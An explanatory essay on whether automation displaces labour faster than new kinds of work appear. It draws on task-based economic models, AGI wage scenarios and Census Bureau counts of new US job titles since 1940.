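# Is automation displacing labour faster than new kinds of work appear? The evidence from job titles, machine capabilities and employment

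## Job titles, tasks and capabilities

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. It has ended whole occupations, while new ones have kept appearing. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) note that US statistical agencies recognised no web designers before 1990 and no data scientists before 2018, and that about 60 per cent of Americans at work in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. New work makes up for the work lost to machines only if it appears at least as fast, so this record does not by itself prove that the economy replaces lost work, though many people take it as proof. The question of which happens faster is older than computers, but artificial intelligence has made it pressing again.

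### One job taken apart

"Radiologist" is a job title, the name that workers, employers and statistical offices use for a job. The job is a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that each produce something. Matt Robinson, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, lists a radiologist's tasks as finding abnormalities on a scan, checking them against the patient's history, judging how urgent they are, passing on the result and signing the report. Autor and Thompson's list also includes managing staff and keeping up with medical research.

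Forecasters go wrong when they assume that automating a job's tasks will eliminate the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and now a Nobel laureate, said that machine learning would outdo radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and that people should stop training them. He was roughly right about the technology. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, including tools that flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Robinson attributes this partly to an ageing population, which limits what the case can prove. A job can survive the automation of some of its tasks, and radiologists even have more work than before, but this is growth in an existing job rather than a new kind of work.

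Below the tasks lie capabilities, general abilities that many tasks draw on. Four of them matter for comparing machines with people.

Perception is the ability to make out what is there by sight, sound or touch, as when a radiologist picks out a faint nodule from the surrounding tissue. Coordination covers two abilities. One is controlling bodily movement, such as steering a biopsy needle to the right spot. The other is arranging several people's work so that it fits together, such as getting the technician, the surgeon and the ward to act on a finding in the right order. A machine may well be capable of one kind of coordination but not the other.

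Adaptivity is the ability to cope when circumstances change or when the instructions do not make clear what to do. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls such conditions "messiness", meaning that the instructions are ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps. A radiologist faces it whenever a referring doctor's request is vague or a patient's anatomy is unusual. Finally, knowledge retrieval is finding relevant existing knowledge, such as which diseases produce a given pattern on a scan.

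Some of that knowledge is codified, or written down, so a student can learn it from text. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, like the trained eye of someone who has looked at fifty thousand scans, and people who have it often cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". While programmers had to spell out every step, machines could not do a great deal of work because it required tacit knowledge. Autor and Thompson think that machine learning has arguably overcome this barrier, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rule.

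A task can require several capabilities, each of which may also be used in other tasks. Spotting a tumour takes both perception and knowledge, and perception is also needed to screen luggage, sort fruit and grade timber. Improvements in machine vision are therefore relevant to all these jobs, and equally to jobs that have no name yet but will depend on looking at things.

### What a machine does to a job

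Suppose a hospital buys software that reads routine chest scans. Its radiologists now spend fewer hours on each scan. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks. Scans also become cheaper, so doctors order more of them, and whoever pays the bills has money left for other things that people make. This is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production raises output and spending. Somebody also has to do the new tasks of auditing the software's mistakes and deciding which scans it may handle alone. This is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets these effects against each other in a model of the whole economy, in which new tasks always raise the share of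 income that goes to workers.

Other software makes a worker's output more valuable without taking over the work. Economists call this augmentation. For example, a program that sharpens a blurred image makes the radiologist's reading more valuable but does not read the image itself.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If a radiologist had ten tasks and software could do or speed up four of them, exposure would be 40 per cent. The figure would be the same if the hospital dismissed half its radiologists, hired more, or never bought the software. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats exposure as "a technological possibility", not a forecast of job losses.

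New work means employment in job titles that did not exist at a stated earlier date, so a data scientist is in new work measured against 1990 but not against 2020. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) dates each title by its first appearance in the US Census Bureau's index of occupations. The Bureau adds a title only after enough people have reported it, so the index lags the economy, sometimes by many years. Autor and Thompson mention that "sommelier" was not recognised before 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers for generations.

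### Four yardsticks for keeping up

A hypothetical town has 150 adults, 100 of whom work. They produce goods worth 1,000 a day and earn 6 each, or 600 in total. The labour share, the part of national or industry income that goes to workers, is therefore 60 per cent, which is about what Autor and Thompson give for industrialised countries today. Machines then take over the work of 20 people, and over the next few years 20 jobs with new titles open up. By then, daily output has risen to 1,250, the wage to 6.50 and the adult population to 170.

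New work has kept up if measured by the number of jobs, which is still 100, but not by the share of adults in work, which has fallen from 67 per cent to 59. Wages have risen 8 per cent, so workers are better off by that measure. However, they now receive 650 out of 1,250, and the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to 52. The wage would have had to reach 7.50 to keep the share at 60 per cent.

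Something like the last of these has happened in the United States. According to Autor, Chin and colleagues, the labour share there has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s, or about a tenth of its earlier level.

Whether automation appears to have helped or harmed an occupation can depend on whether we look at wages or employment. Autor and Thompson followed accounting clerks and inventory clerks over some forty years, as computers took over routine tasks from both. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent. Autor and Thompson's explanation is that software took over the easy part of the accounting clerk's job, filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do. Scanners and stock systems took over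 the difficult part of the inventory clerk's job and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do. Multiplying the changes in wages and employment shows that total pay fell by about 5 per cent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

The number of jobs is probably the weakest of the four measures for this question. Most adults need a wage and will accept worse-paid work rather than none, so a fall in demand for labour can lower pay while nearly everyone stays in work. The labour share comes closer to measuring the balance between people and machines in production, though it also changes for other reasons, such as employers' power to set prices and wages.

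### Net figures and gross flows

The imaginary town lost 20 jobs and gained 20 new ones, so its net change in employment was zero. The 20 losses and 20 gains are the gross flows. The net change would also be zero in a town where no jobs were lost or created.

Actual gross job flows are large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) splits American job growth from 1982 to 1998, when computers spread through offices, by employer age. Payrolls grew by an average of 1.80 million jobs a year, with firms in their first year adding 2.78 million and existing firms losing nearly a million on balance. That loss is also a net figure, which combines gains at expanding companies with losses at those that cut staff or closed.

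These are flows between firms, and they do not measure displacement. Firms shrink for many reasons besides machines, new firms may hire for familiar occupations, and old firms may invent new tasks. The figures do show how much churn can occur even when the total is healthy.

Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll statistics record job losses promptly but job creation late, because a company can cut its support staff as soon as the software works, whereas a founder may spend a long time on an unfinished product before hiring anyone. If they are right, displacement will look worse than it is for some years after any new technology arrives. But an optimist could use the same argument to dismiss real losses for just as long, so it needs evidence that the new jobs do eventually appear.

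Gross flows also matter because the losers and the gainers are mostly different people. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists whose diagnostic skill loses its value will become AI researchers.

### The dispute since 1891

Robinson recounts that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggary. The standard reply to such fears is that they assume there is a fixed amount of work to go round, a belief the British economist David Schloss attacked in 1891 as the theory of the "Lump of Labour".

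In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, Schloss discusses workers who held back their effort. He describes a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine and, after switching to piecework, produced about twice as many. The man felt guilty, saying, "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss thought this no better than objecting to machinery. By the same reasoning, he argued, farmers should give up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron for wooden, and end up scratching the ground with their fingers.

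That argument refutes the idea that the amount of work is fixed. It does not show that work grows as fast as machines take it over, and Schloss did not try to show this, remarking that a full treatment would lead too far afield. He did not assume that rising output would automatically benefit workers, and he wanted them to win a "far ampler share" of the national income as well.

Autor, Chin and colleagues supply the argument that Schloss left out, which is that higher productivity raises what consumers can buy and, because consumers' wants have no limit, there will always be more work. But they point out that demand for labour rises in proportion to productivity only if labour's share of income stays constant. It did for much of the twentieth century, which may be why the argument looked safe.

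In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as what happens when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. This definition doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, since the uses of labour may be growing, but too slowly. Keynes called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he was less hopeful about jobs than that phrase suggests. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times within a century, and thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. They would then have to share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

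The economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief did not think the displacement of labour was temporary. His chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, compares workers with horses. Steam and electricity had replaced muscle but left people to guide the machines, and wages rose because guiding took thought. Leontief argued that computers were now taking over the thinking, and that human labour would become less important, as horses had when tractors came. Lower wages could delay this, as smaller rations of oats might have kept some horses on the farm longer. But wages cannot fall below what people need to live on, and Leontief saw no limit to the improvement of machines.

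Leontief also saw why employment figures would not settle the matter. They combine the jobs created as spending shifts towards services with the jobs lost as electronics replace workers. The shift must slow once services make up most of the economy, and Leontief predicted that displacement would then prevail. He warned against productivity figures too. If a telephone exchange handles the same number of calls while automatic switchboards replace its 1,500 operators, output per operator rises every year and becomes infinite when the last one leaves.

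The comparison with horses is incomplete because people who lose their jobs, unlike horses, can learn another trade. Leontief himself limited the claim to workers who follow specific instructions, and thought machines were incapable of creative imagination. The horses' fate is therefore a fair warning only if machines come to match people in whatever the next trade requires. Judging whether they will requires evidence about machines' capabilities, which employment figures and lists of occupations cannot provide.

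The objection to counting job titles is that their number can grow even as machines acquire the capabilities that both old and new jobs require. A longer list of occupations would then be good evidence that new tasks keep appearing, but not that employers will need people to do them for long.

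## The theory of displacement and new tasks

For decades, economists' standard models ruled out machines taking over both old and new work. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, attributes this to the models' assumption that technology makes workers or machines more productive at what they already do. In these models, an invention could widen the gap between graduates' pay and everyone else's, but it could not lower anyone's wage. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane modelled jobs as sets of tasks, which allowed machines to replace people in some of them. But they assumed that machines could not do tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, such as medical diagnosis and driving. Machines now do a good deal of both.

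Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped the fixed boundary between human and machine tasks and let automation extend across the whole range of tasks. Most researchers in the current dispute use their model or a close variant of it.

### A line of tasks

Making a shirt takes many tasks, from spinning yarn and weaving cloth to design, bookkeeping and sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo place all the tasks in an economy on a line, in order of people's advantage over machines, which is greatest at the top. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines can do every task below a threshold on the line, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. People could also do the tasks below I, but Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines do them more cheaply, so firms use machines for all of them.

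An invention that lets machines do more tasks raises I and shortens the part of the line where people work. A new task enters at the top and raises N. Because the line has a fixed length, its bottom end moves up too, and an old task that machines were doing drops out of production. Acemoglu and Restrepo give computerised design and new methods of market research as examples of new tasks in textiles.

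The demand for labour in this model is measured by the wage bill, which is everything employers pay their workers and equals output multiplied by the labour share. Automation can raise or lower the wage bill, because the displacement effect lowers the labour share while the productivity effect raises output, and either effect can be larger. New tasks raise both output and, through the reinstatement effect, the labour share, so in this model they always increase the demand for labour.

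A third kind of progress leaves the threshold where it is. If power looms get faster at weaving they already do, output rises without workers losing any tasks, so the demand for labour goes up. People who point out that technology usually helps workers are often thinking of this case.

The labour share follows from a formula:

labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Here w is the wage and r is the cost of renting machinery, each adjusted for productivity. Γ (gamma) is the weight of people's tasks among all tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. When σ equals 1, the fraction of income spent on each task does not depend on the task's cost. The last term in the formula then becomes 1, and the labour share is Γ, which in this case equals N − I, the share of tasks that people do. For other values of σ the relative cost of labour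 matters too, but automation still lowers Γ and new human tasks still raise it.

The simple case also shows how much cheaper than a worker a machine has to be before automation helps workers as a group. Suppose people do 65 per cent of tasks and machines take over one more percentage point. The labour share falls from 65 to 64 per cent, which cuts the wage bill by about 1.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the productivity effect implies that a machine that does the work at half a worker's cost raises output by about 0.7 per cent, which offsets less than half of the loss. The wage bill rises only if the machine does the work for less than about a fifth of what a worker costs. These figures hold the number of workers and the stock of machinery constant. Firms usually respond to automation by investing in more machinery, which helps wages somewhat.

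Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. The same machine is also more likely to hurt workers where wages are low, because it saves employers less money there.

### Ten new titles, two outcomes

In a hypothetical economy where σ equals 1, people do 65 of 100 equally weighted tasks. Machines take over 15 of the 65. People then gain ten new tasks, which replace ten old tasks that machines did, so people end up with 60. If machines can also do five of the new tasks, people end up with 55.

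| | Tasks people do | Labour share | Rise in output needed to keep the wage bill level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65 | 65% | none |
| Machines take over 15 tasks | 50 | 50% | 30% |
| Ten new human tasks replace ten machine tasks | 60 | 60% | 8.3% |
| Machines can do five of the ten new tasks | 55 | 55% | 18.2% |

The last column is the old labour share divided by the new one, so 65/60 gives 1.083 and 65/55 gives 1.182. American output per head grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. At that pace, an 8.3 per cent rise takes about five years and an 18.2 per cent rise takes about eleven.

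A list of occupations could gain the same ten titles whether or not machines later took over five of the tasks. The Census Bureau adds titles after a delay, so those five tasks must have employed people for a while. But the number of titles added in a decade doesn't fall when machines take over the work afterwards.

The model excludes the bottom row of the table by definition. Acemoglu and Restrepo note in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better than people, but they use the term "new tasks" only for those that suit people. This is harmless within the model, which describes what such tasks do when they appear, but it causes problems if someone treats a list of new job titles as a list of new tasks in this sense. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate reinstatement from changes in industries' labour shares, not from titles. They find that it matched displacement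 in the United States from 1947 to 1987 but has fallen behind since.

### The argument against counting titles

Susskind, an economist at Oxford and King's College London, uses the term task encroachment for machines gradually taking on more kinds of tasks. Economists usually assume that this only increases displacement, but Susskind argues that it also weakens the forces that are supposed to offset displacement. Richer consumers buy more, including new kinds of products, but this creates work for people only if people are the cheapest way to do the tasks involved. Tallow candles once needed skilled makers, but a modern candle-maker's skill interests mainly enthusiasts. Susskind calls the belief that people will remain the best choice for whatever tasks come next the superiority assumption.

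Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Machines keep acquiring the capabilities that people's work draws on, with no fixed limit.
2. New tasks draw on the same capabilities as old ones.
3. Where machines have the capabilities that a task requires, firms use machines for it.
4. Buyers care about the result and not about who produced it.
5. As people do a smaller share of tasks, their pay falls relative to output.

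If all five premises hold, new titles can keep appearing while the labour share drifts towards zero. A count of titles may mislead even if that forecast is wrong, provided machines sometimes take over new tasks as they took over old ones.

Susskind argues that no economic law guarantees enough demand for the tasks left to people to keep everyone who wants a job in decently paid work. Some tasks may prove impossible or unprofitable to automate, and law or custom may reserve others for people. The argument does not depend on what Susskind calls frictional technological unemployment, which can occur even when there is plenty of work, because displaced workers lack the skills for the new jobs, live in the wrong place or think the work beneath them. Susskind has made this case for years, but in a lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind (2026) expresses optimism about the future of AI and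 work.

The YouTuber CGP Grey presented a popular version of this argument in *Humans Need Not Apply*, a fifteen-minute video released in August 2014. According to Fortune (2014), Grey makes the same comparison as Leontief, likening people today to horses in 1915, when the world's horse population peaked. Roggeveen, of the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, quotes the narration: "Horses aren't unemployed now because they got lazy as a species; they're unemployable."

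Grey also responds to people who count new occupations by counting workers instead. Barker's blog post *Humans Need Not Apply*, which shares the video's title, describes a ranking near the end of the video that orders kinds of work by employment. The only fairly new entry is computer programmer, in thirty-third place, and the 32 above it account for 45 per cent of jobs. Counting workers is the better method, but Grey concludes too much from the ranking, because old kinds of work are not necessarily easy to automate and broad categories hide new specialties.

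The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can take up other work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's growth model, as Susskind's chapter reports it, that work appears because displaced workers become cheap to hire, which gives inventors a reason to devise tasks for them.

Susskind asks why the falling price of horses didn't give inventors the same reason to create new tasks for them, since nobody found horses new work on anything like the old scale. Susskind's answer is that machines had overtaken everything a horse could do, so no new task could be built around horses, however cheap they became. The price mechanism works only while people can do things that machines can't do, or can do only at greater cost.

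### Comparative advantage

Premise 3 assumes that firms will use machines for any task that machines can do. Susskind's later essay *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives the counterexample of the footballer Lionel Messi, imagined as the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave knitting to others, because it would take time away from football. By the principle of comparative advantage, a producer who is better at everything does best to concentrate on the work where the lead is worth most. The same would apply to machines that outdid people at every task, as long as there were too few of them to do everything. Cost already keeps people in some tasks that machines can do, such as folding laundry, where a cleaner is cheaper than a robot. Firms may also leave a task with a worker because it is hard to separate from the rest of the job.

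The essay concedes that this shows only that some work would remain, not that it would pay enough to live on. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what it would pay. It assumes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power (compute), and that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. A worker's labour is then worth the compute it saves. If replicating an hour of nursing took 100 units of compute, and each unit could earn 30 cents elsewhere, the nurse's hour would be worth 30 dollars even though a machine could do the job. No employer would pay more, since the machine would then be cheaper.

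Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to a common comparison between people facing advanced AI and ants facing people. People might find it worthwhile to trade with ants, despite being vastly more capable, because people's time has other uses.

Compute is scarce, at least for now. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can together perform about 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Total capacity would have to double about 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. But this comparison overstates the compute needed to do people's work, because many tasks need far less computation than a brain uses on them. A computer can add two numbers in a single operation, for example.

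Restrepo explains why people and machines would not keep specialising in separate tasks, even though the theory of trade might suggest they would. The number of people is roughly constant, while compute keeps growing. If only people produced something the economy could not grow without, its supply would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and it would become worthwhile to use compute to produce it too. Similarly, in trade, a large enough partner makes both goods and sets the price of each.

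Wages in this economy therefore settle at a ceiling, the value of the compute that a person's work saves, while output grows along with compute, so the labour share goes to zero. Total wages, however, never fall below their level before AI. If a representative 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced as before, they would earn the old wage. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output, and a competitive economy would already have made that gain.

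This argument applies to workers as a group, and those with particular skills can still lose heavily. It also fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land or energy, because the AI economy would then bid against the zone for it. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of such inputs, and adds that combined income from land and wages would still rise, though that would be little help to workers who rent their homes.

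Comparative advantage is a good reason to reject premise 3 and expect people to keep working. Whether new work "keeps up" then depends on the measure, because employment and total pay may hold steady while workers' share of income disappears. Comparative advantage also doesn't support counting job titles, because the wage ceiling is the same for an old task and a new one if both take the same compute to replicate.

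### Bottleneck tasks

The table of 100 tasks has premise 5 built into it, since every task keeps the same weight however cheap the others become. In practice, a task that people still do may become more valuable when machines make the other tasks cheaper. A hospital that can read ten times as many scans needs more biopsies, and if only people can perform biopsies, the pay for that work goes up. Such tasks are bottlenecks, which correspond to a σ below 1 in the labour-share formula. Acemoglu and Restrepo adopt an estimate of 0.8 for American industries.

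The effect at that value is fairly weak. Suppose labour and machinery start at the same effective cost and people do 65 per cent of tasks. If people's share of tasks falls to 60 per cent, labour must become 2.9 times as expensive relative to machinery to keep the labour share at 65 per cent. If their share of tasks falls to 55 per cent, labour must become 8.1 times as expensive. Chips that double in performance every two years at a constant price would produce these changes in about three and six years, but most machinery improves far more slowly.

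Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that the advantage workers have from doing bottleneck tasks can also disappear abruptly. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all tasks that people can. In their basic model, one unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as one worker. While there is plenty of machinery for the tasks that machines can do, labour is scarce and wages are high. As machines become able to do more tasks, the machinery is spread more thinly and displaced workers crowd into the fewer tasks that remain. At some point labour stops being scarce, people start working alongside machines on automated tasks, and the wage drops to the return on a unit of machinery.

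In the model, this happens when machines can do three-quarters of all tasks, if the economy has enough machinery to do the work of three people for each actual worker. With twice as much machinery, the threshold rises to six-sevenths. Wages can therefore collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do, and they can recover if investment catches up. Wages in this model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the building of machines, and new job titles play no part.

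Restrepo is more pessimistic about bottlenecks in the long run. Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that must either expand as the economy grows or become extremely expensive, and suggests energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. The expense makes automation worthwhile, so all bottleneck work is eventually automated. People may keep some of what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Possible examples are hospitality, the arts, design and judging, and Restrepo adds academic economics. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. Firms would leave this work to people because enough of them will do it cheaply, so pay would stay below the cost of automating it.

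How long a bottleneck protects its workers depends on what is holding automation back. If compute is short, machines take over a trade's tasks gradually and workers move to the tasks that remain. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, firms adopt it as soon as it works, and wages can fall suddenly. The worst case is when a trade's last task is automated, because its workers have no other tasks to move to and had been earning a premium for their scarcity. An occupation may therefore look healthiest, with rising pay and hiring, shortly before machines displace it, so strong demand for a new specialty is limited evidence that the work will last.

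### Tasks that machines never reach

Bottlenecks protect people permanently only if machines never become able to do some bottleneck tasks, in which case premise 1 is false. Korinek and Suh treat this as a question about how tasks are distributed by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to perform each task. Machines can do every task below a frontier of complexity, and that frontier rises as computing improves.

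If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough tasks are very complex, machines never automate them all and wages may rise forever. If there is no limit but very complex tasks are too rare, wages eventually collapse, although some tasks always remain for people. If there is a limit, machines automate every task in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save and invest.

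Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines automate a constant fraction of tasks each period, and wages and output grow much as they did over the past century. Two others reach full automation, one within twenty years and the other within five. Output grows about ten times as fast as in the first, and in the twenty-year case wages rise at first but collapse before full automation arrives, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough machinery to make labour scarce again.

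The dates in the simulations are inputs, taken from Hinton's estimate in May 2023 that AGI might be five to twenty years away. Hinton's earlier timetable for radiologists is a reason for caution about them. The simulations do show that the results depend heavily on the shape of the tail, which nobody has measured.

Korinek and Suh argue that there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If thinking is a form of computation, premise 1 is hard to deny as a statement about what is possible. A stronger objection is that a task may be possible to automate in principle but stay too expensive to automate for decades, during which people need jobs. Susskind expects automation to move faster, because machines have gone on to do things that economists had said they could not.

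### Work that buyers want a person to do

Premise 4 is false for at least some goods. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997. Garry Kasparov, the champion they beat, thought for a while that the future lay in teams of a player and a machine, but by 2017 a human partner added little or nothing. Yet chess between people became more popular than at any time since 1972. Susskind infers that spectators value the contest between human minds as well as good moves, and that similar motives support hand-made furniture, live sport and some care of the sick and dying. Many people also believe that a person ought to pass sentence in court or decide to fire a weapon, even if a machine would do it better.

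Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. This result depends almost entirely on how many such jobs there would be. Chess is popular but supports very few professional players, and no one can say how much of their income people would spend on human service if the machine alternative were excellent and nearly free.

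Tastes can also change. The essay suggests that patients may not always prefer a human doctor if machines become good enough, and that people might even come to prize art because a machine made it. Restrepo imagines a machine therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a human one. A fair number of people might. But if only a few do, their preference raises the quality that a machine must reach without keeping machines out of the work.

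This reply does not support using the count of job titles as evidence either. Demand for human providers could keep millions of people employed in some of the oldest occupations, such as priest, judge, nurse and waiter, without adding any new titles.

### New expertise

The count could be defended by denying premise 2. Autor and colleagues argue that new work creates demand for expertise that did not exist before. Expertise has market value when production needs it and few people have it. A title's place in the Census Bureau's index suggests that production needs the expertise, and because the work is new, few people have mastered it yet. If that is right, new titles mark work in which people temporarily have expertise that neither machines nor other people can supply. Autor and colleagues do find that new work pays more than comparable old work.

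They add that the task model fits history only with something of this kind. Automation is rarely reversed, so without new work the labour share should have fallen almost continuously, and people should have been left with an ever narrower set of activities. Instead, the share has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of work has grown. They nevertheless see a real possibility of "asymptotic task encroachment", in which machines absorb an expanding set of tasks until the labour share reaches zero. In their view, the old dismissal of the lump of labour does not rule this out.

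Korinek and Suh reply that innovation creates new work by recombining old, smaller tasks. They break jobs into what they call atomistic tasks, which are much smaller than the tasks in official job descriptions and close to basic functions of the brain. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, arranging an argument, speaking, reading the students' faces and marking their problem sets. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was a new task when they wrote, but it consisted of deciding what output is wanted, drafting an instruction, reading the result, judging it and trying again, all of which people had done long before.

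The example is persuasive about the component skills, but a new combination of them can still take time to learn. People had long been able to read, judge and revise, yet the first prompt engineers had to find out which instructions worked. A machine with the same general abilities would also have to find this out, unless it could learn from records of what those engineers did. So Premise 2 can be true of capabilities even when a new specialty gives people a head start.

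So the disagreement is about how long workers' head start lasts. Autor and colleagues expect the premium for new expertise to fade as more people acquire it, which in the past could take a generation. If machines acquire it sooner, workers lose the premium and perhaps the task too, and a new title represents a few years of scarce work rather than a career. The date a title enters the index doesn't show how long the work will stay scarce.

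## Counts of new job titles since 1940

Census forms ask Americans to describe their jobs in their own words. Clerks at the Census Bureau look up each answer in an alphabetical index that groups roughly 35,000 titles into a few hundred occupations. They put "fingernail technician", for example, under "miscellaneous personal appearance workers". The Bureau issues a new edition of the index about once a decade, and economists count new work by comparing one edition with the next.

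*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) explains why the index lags behind the economy. When clerks keep meeting a description they cannot place, they bring it to their managers, who add it only if they judge it distinct and common enough. Orville and Wilbur Wright each told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the 1910 census that they were inventors of aeroplanes, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

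Counting new titles takes care because the Bureau does not mark them, and it also rewords old titles and removes gendered ones such as "key boy". Autor and colleagues compared successive editions by computer and then checked the differences by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialisation, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement. They excluded "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. They also searched digitised books and found that the typical new title enters the index at about the time books mention it most, or shortly before.

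Some new titles follow inventions, such as "wind turbine technician" in 2010. Others, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "drama therapist" in 2018, have more to do with tastes and incomes. Few describe wholly new activities. People looked after fingernails long before a title for this work entered the index in 2000. By then, enough people did it for a living to make it a recognised trade.

### Estimating how many people hold new titles

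The index does not record how many people hold each title, so Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009; journal version 2011) imputes the numbers by assuming that workers are spread evenly over the titles in an occupation. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 are new, this method counts 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work.

This method produced the estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 were in work that was new since 1940. Autor and colleagues put the share at 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. They call these estimates approximate, but people who repeat the figure often leave that out. Apollo's *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024), a chart from an investment firm, presents it as a count of whole occupations that did not exist in 1940. But new titles can be specialties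 within occupations that already existed, such as pediatric orthodontist within dentistry.

Lin used a 1971 survey that recorded workers' detailed titles to test the assumption that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in them, which supported Lin's use of the assumption to compare cities. But fewer than a third of the 12,695 titles in the government catalogue appeared in the survey, so the test was a weak check on how many people held new titles nationwide.

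### Reading workers' own descriptions

For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues went back to the job descriptions people had written on their forms. They used full census records for 1940 and 1950, and confidential answers from about 18 million workers in the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, for 2011 and 2014 to 2023. Software matched each description to the most similar index title for that worker's occupation. A worker counted as doing new work only if that title was new and the match was close. Doubtful cases counted as old work.

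By this count, 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. Lin's method, applied to the same titles, gives 32.8 per cent. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers held titles introduced since 1930.

The two methods disagree most in sales, where 45 per cent of the titles are new but only 7 per cent of the workers hold one. They agree almost exactly for technicians. In health services the imputation is too low, at 43 per cent against 54. The imputation is fairly good at identifying which occupations contain most of the country's new work, but much worse at estimating the share of each occupation's workers who do new work.

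The gap probably arises mainly because many new titles have few holders. A new specialty takes years to gain workers, but the imputation gives it a full share from the start. The direct count, however, may be too low. Autor and colleagues treated doubtful matches as old work, and did the same with catch-all additions such as "boat builder, not specified". A cybersecurity analyst who wrote only "analyst" on the form would presumably be counted as old work too. The true share is therefore probably somewhat above 18.3 per cent, but the direct count is still the better guide because it starts from real workers.

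Nobody can make the same check on the 60 per cent figure, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that the software cannot match recent workers to titles from 1970 or earlier. If the imputation exaggerated this figure by the same proportion, about a third of workers would be in titles added since 1940. That is only a rough guess, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 60 per cent figure.

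The direct count also changes how much job growth one can credit to new work. American employment nearly doubled between 1970 and the 2010s. If 18 per cent of workers held titles from after 1970, most of the additional jobs were in titles that already existed, such as nurse, driver, cook and manager.

### Who gets new work

Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, Autor and colleagues find that workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new titles and those over 55 the least. Education matters more than age. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to be in new work, a large difference when the average is 18.3 per cent. New titles are also more common among women than men, white workers than those from most other racial or ethnic groups, city dwellers than rural workers, and employees than the self-employed.

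In 1950, more than four in ten workers with new titles were in production or clerical jobs, in the middle of the pay scale. In recent years, more than four in ten have been professionals or managers, the two best-paid groups. For people without a four-year degree, however, new work has shifted towards health and personal services, which usually pay less. Production and clerical jobs now provide less than a quarter of their new work, down from over 40 per cent.

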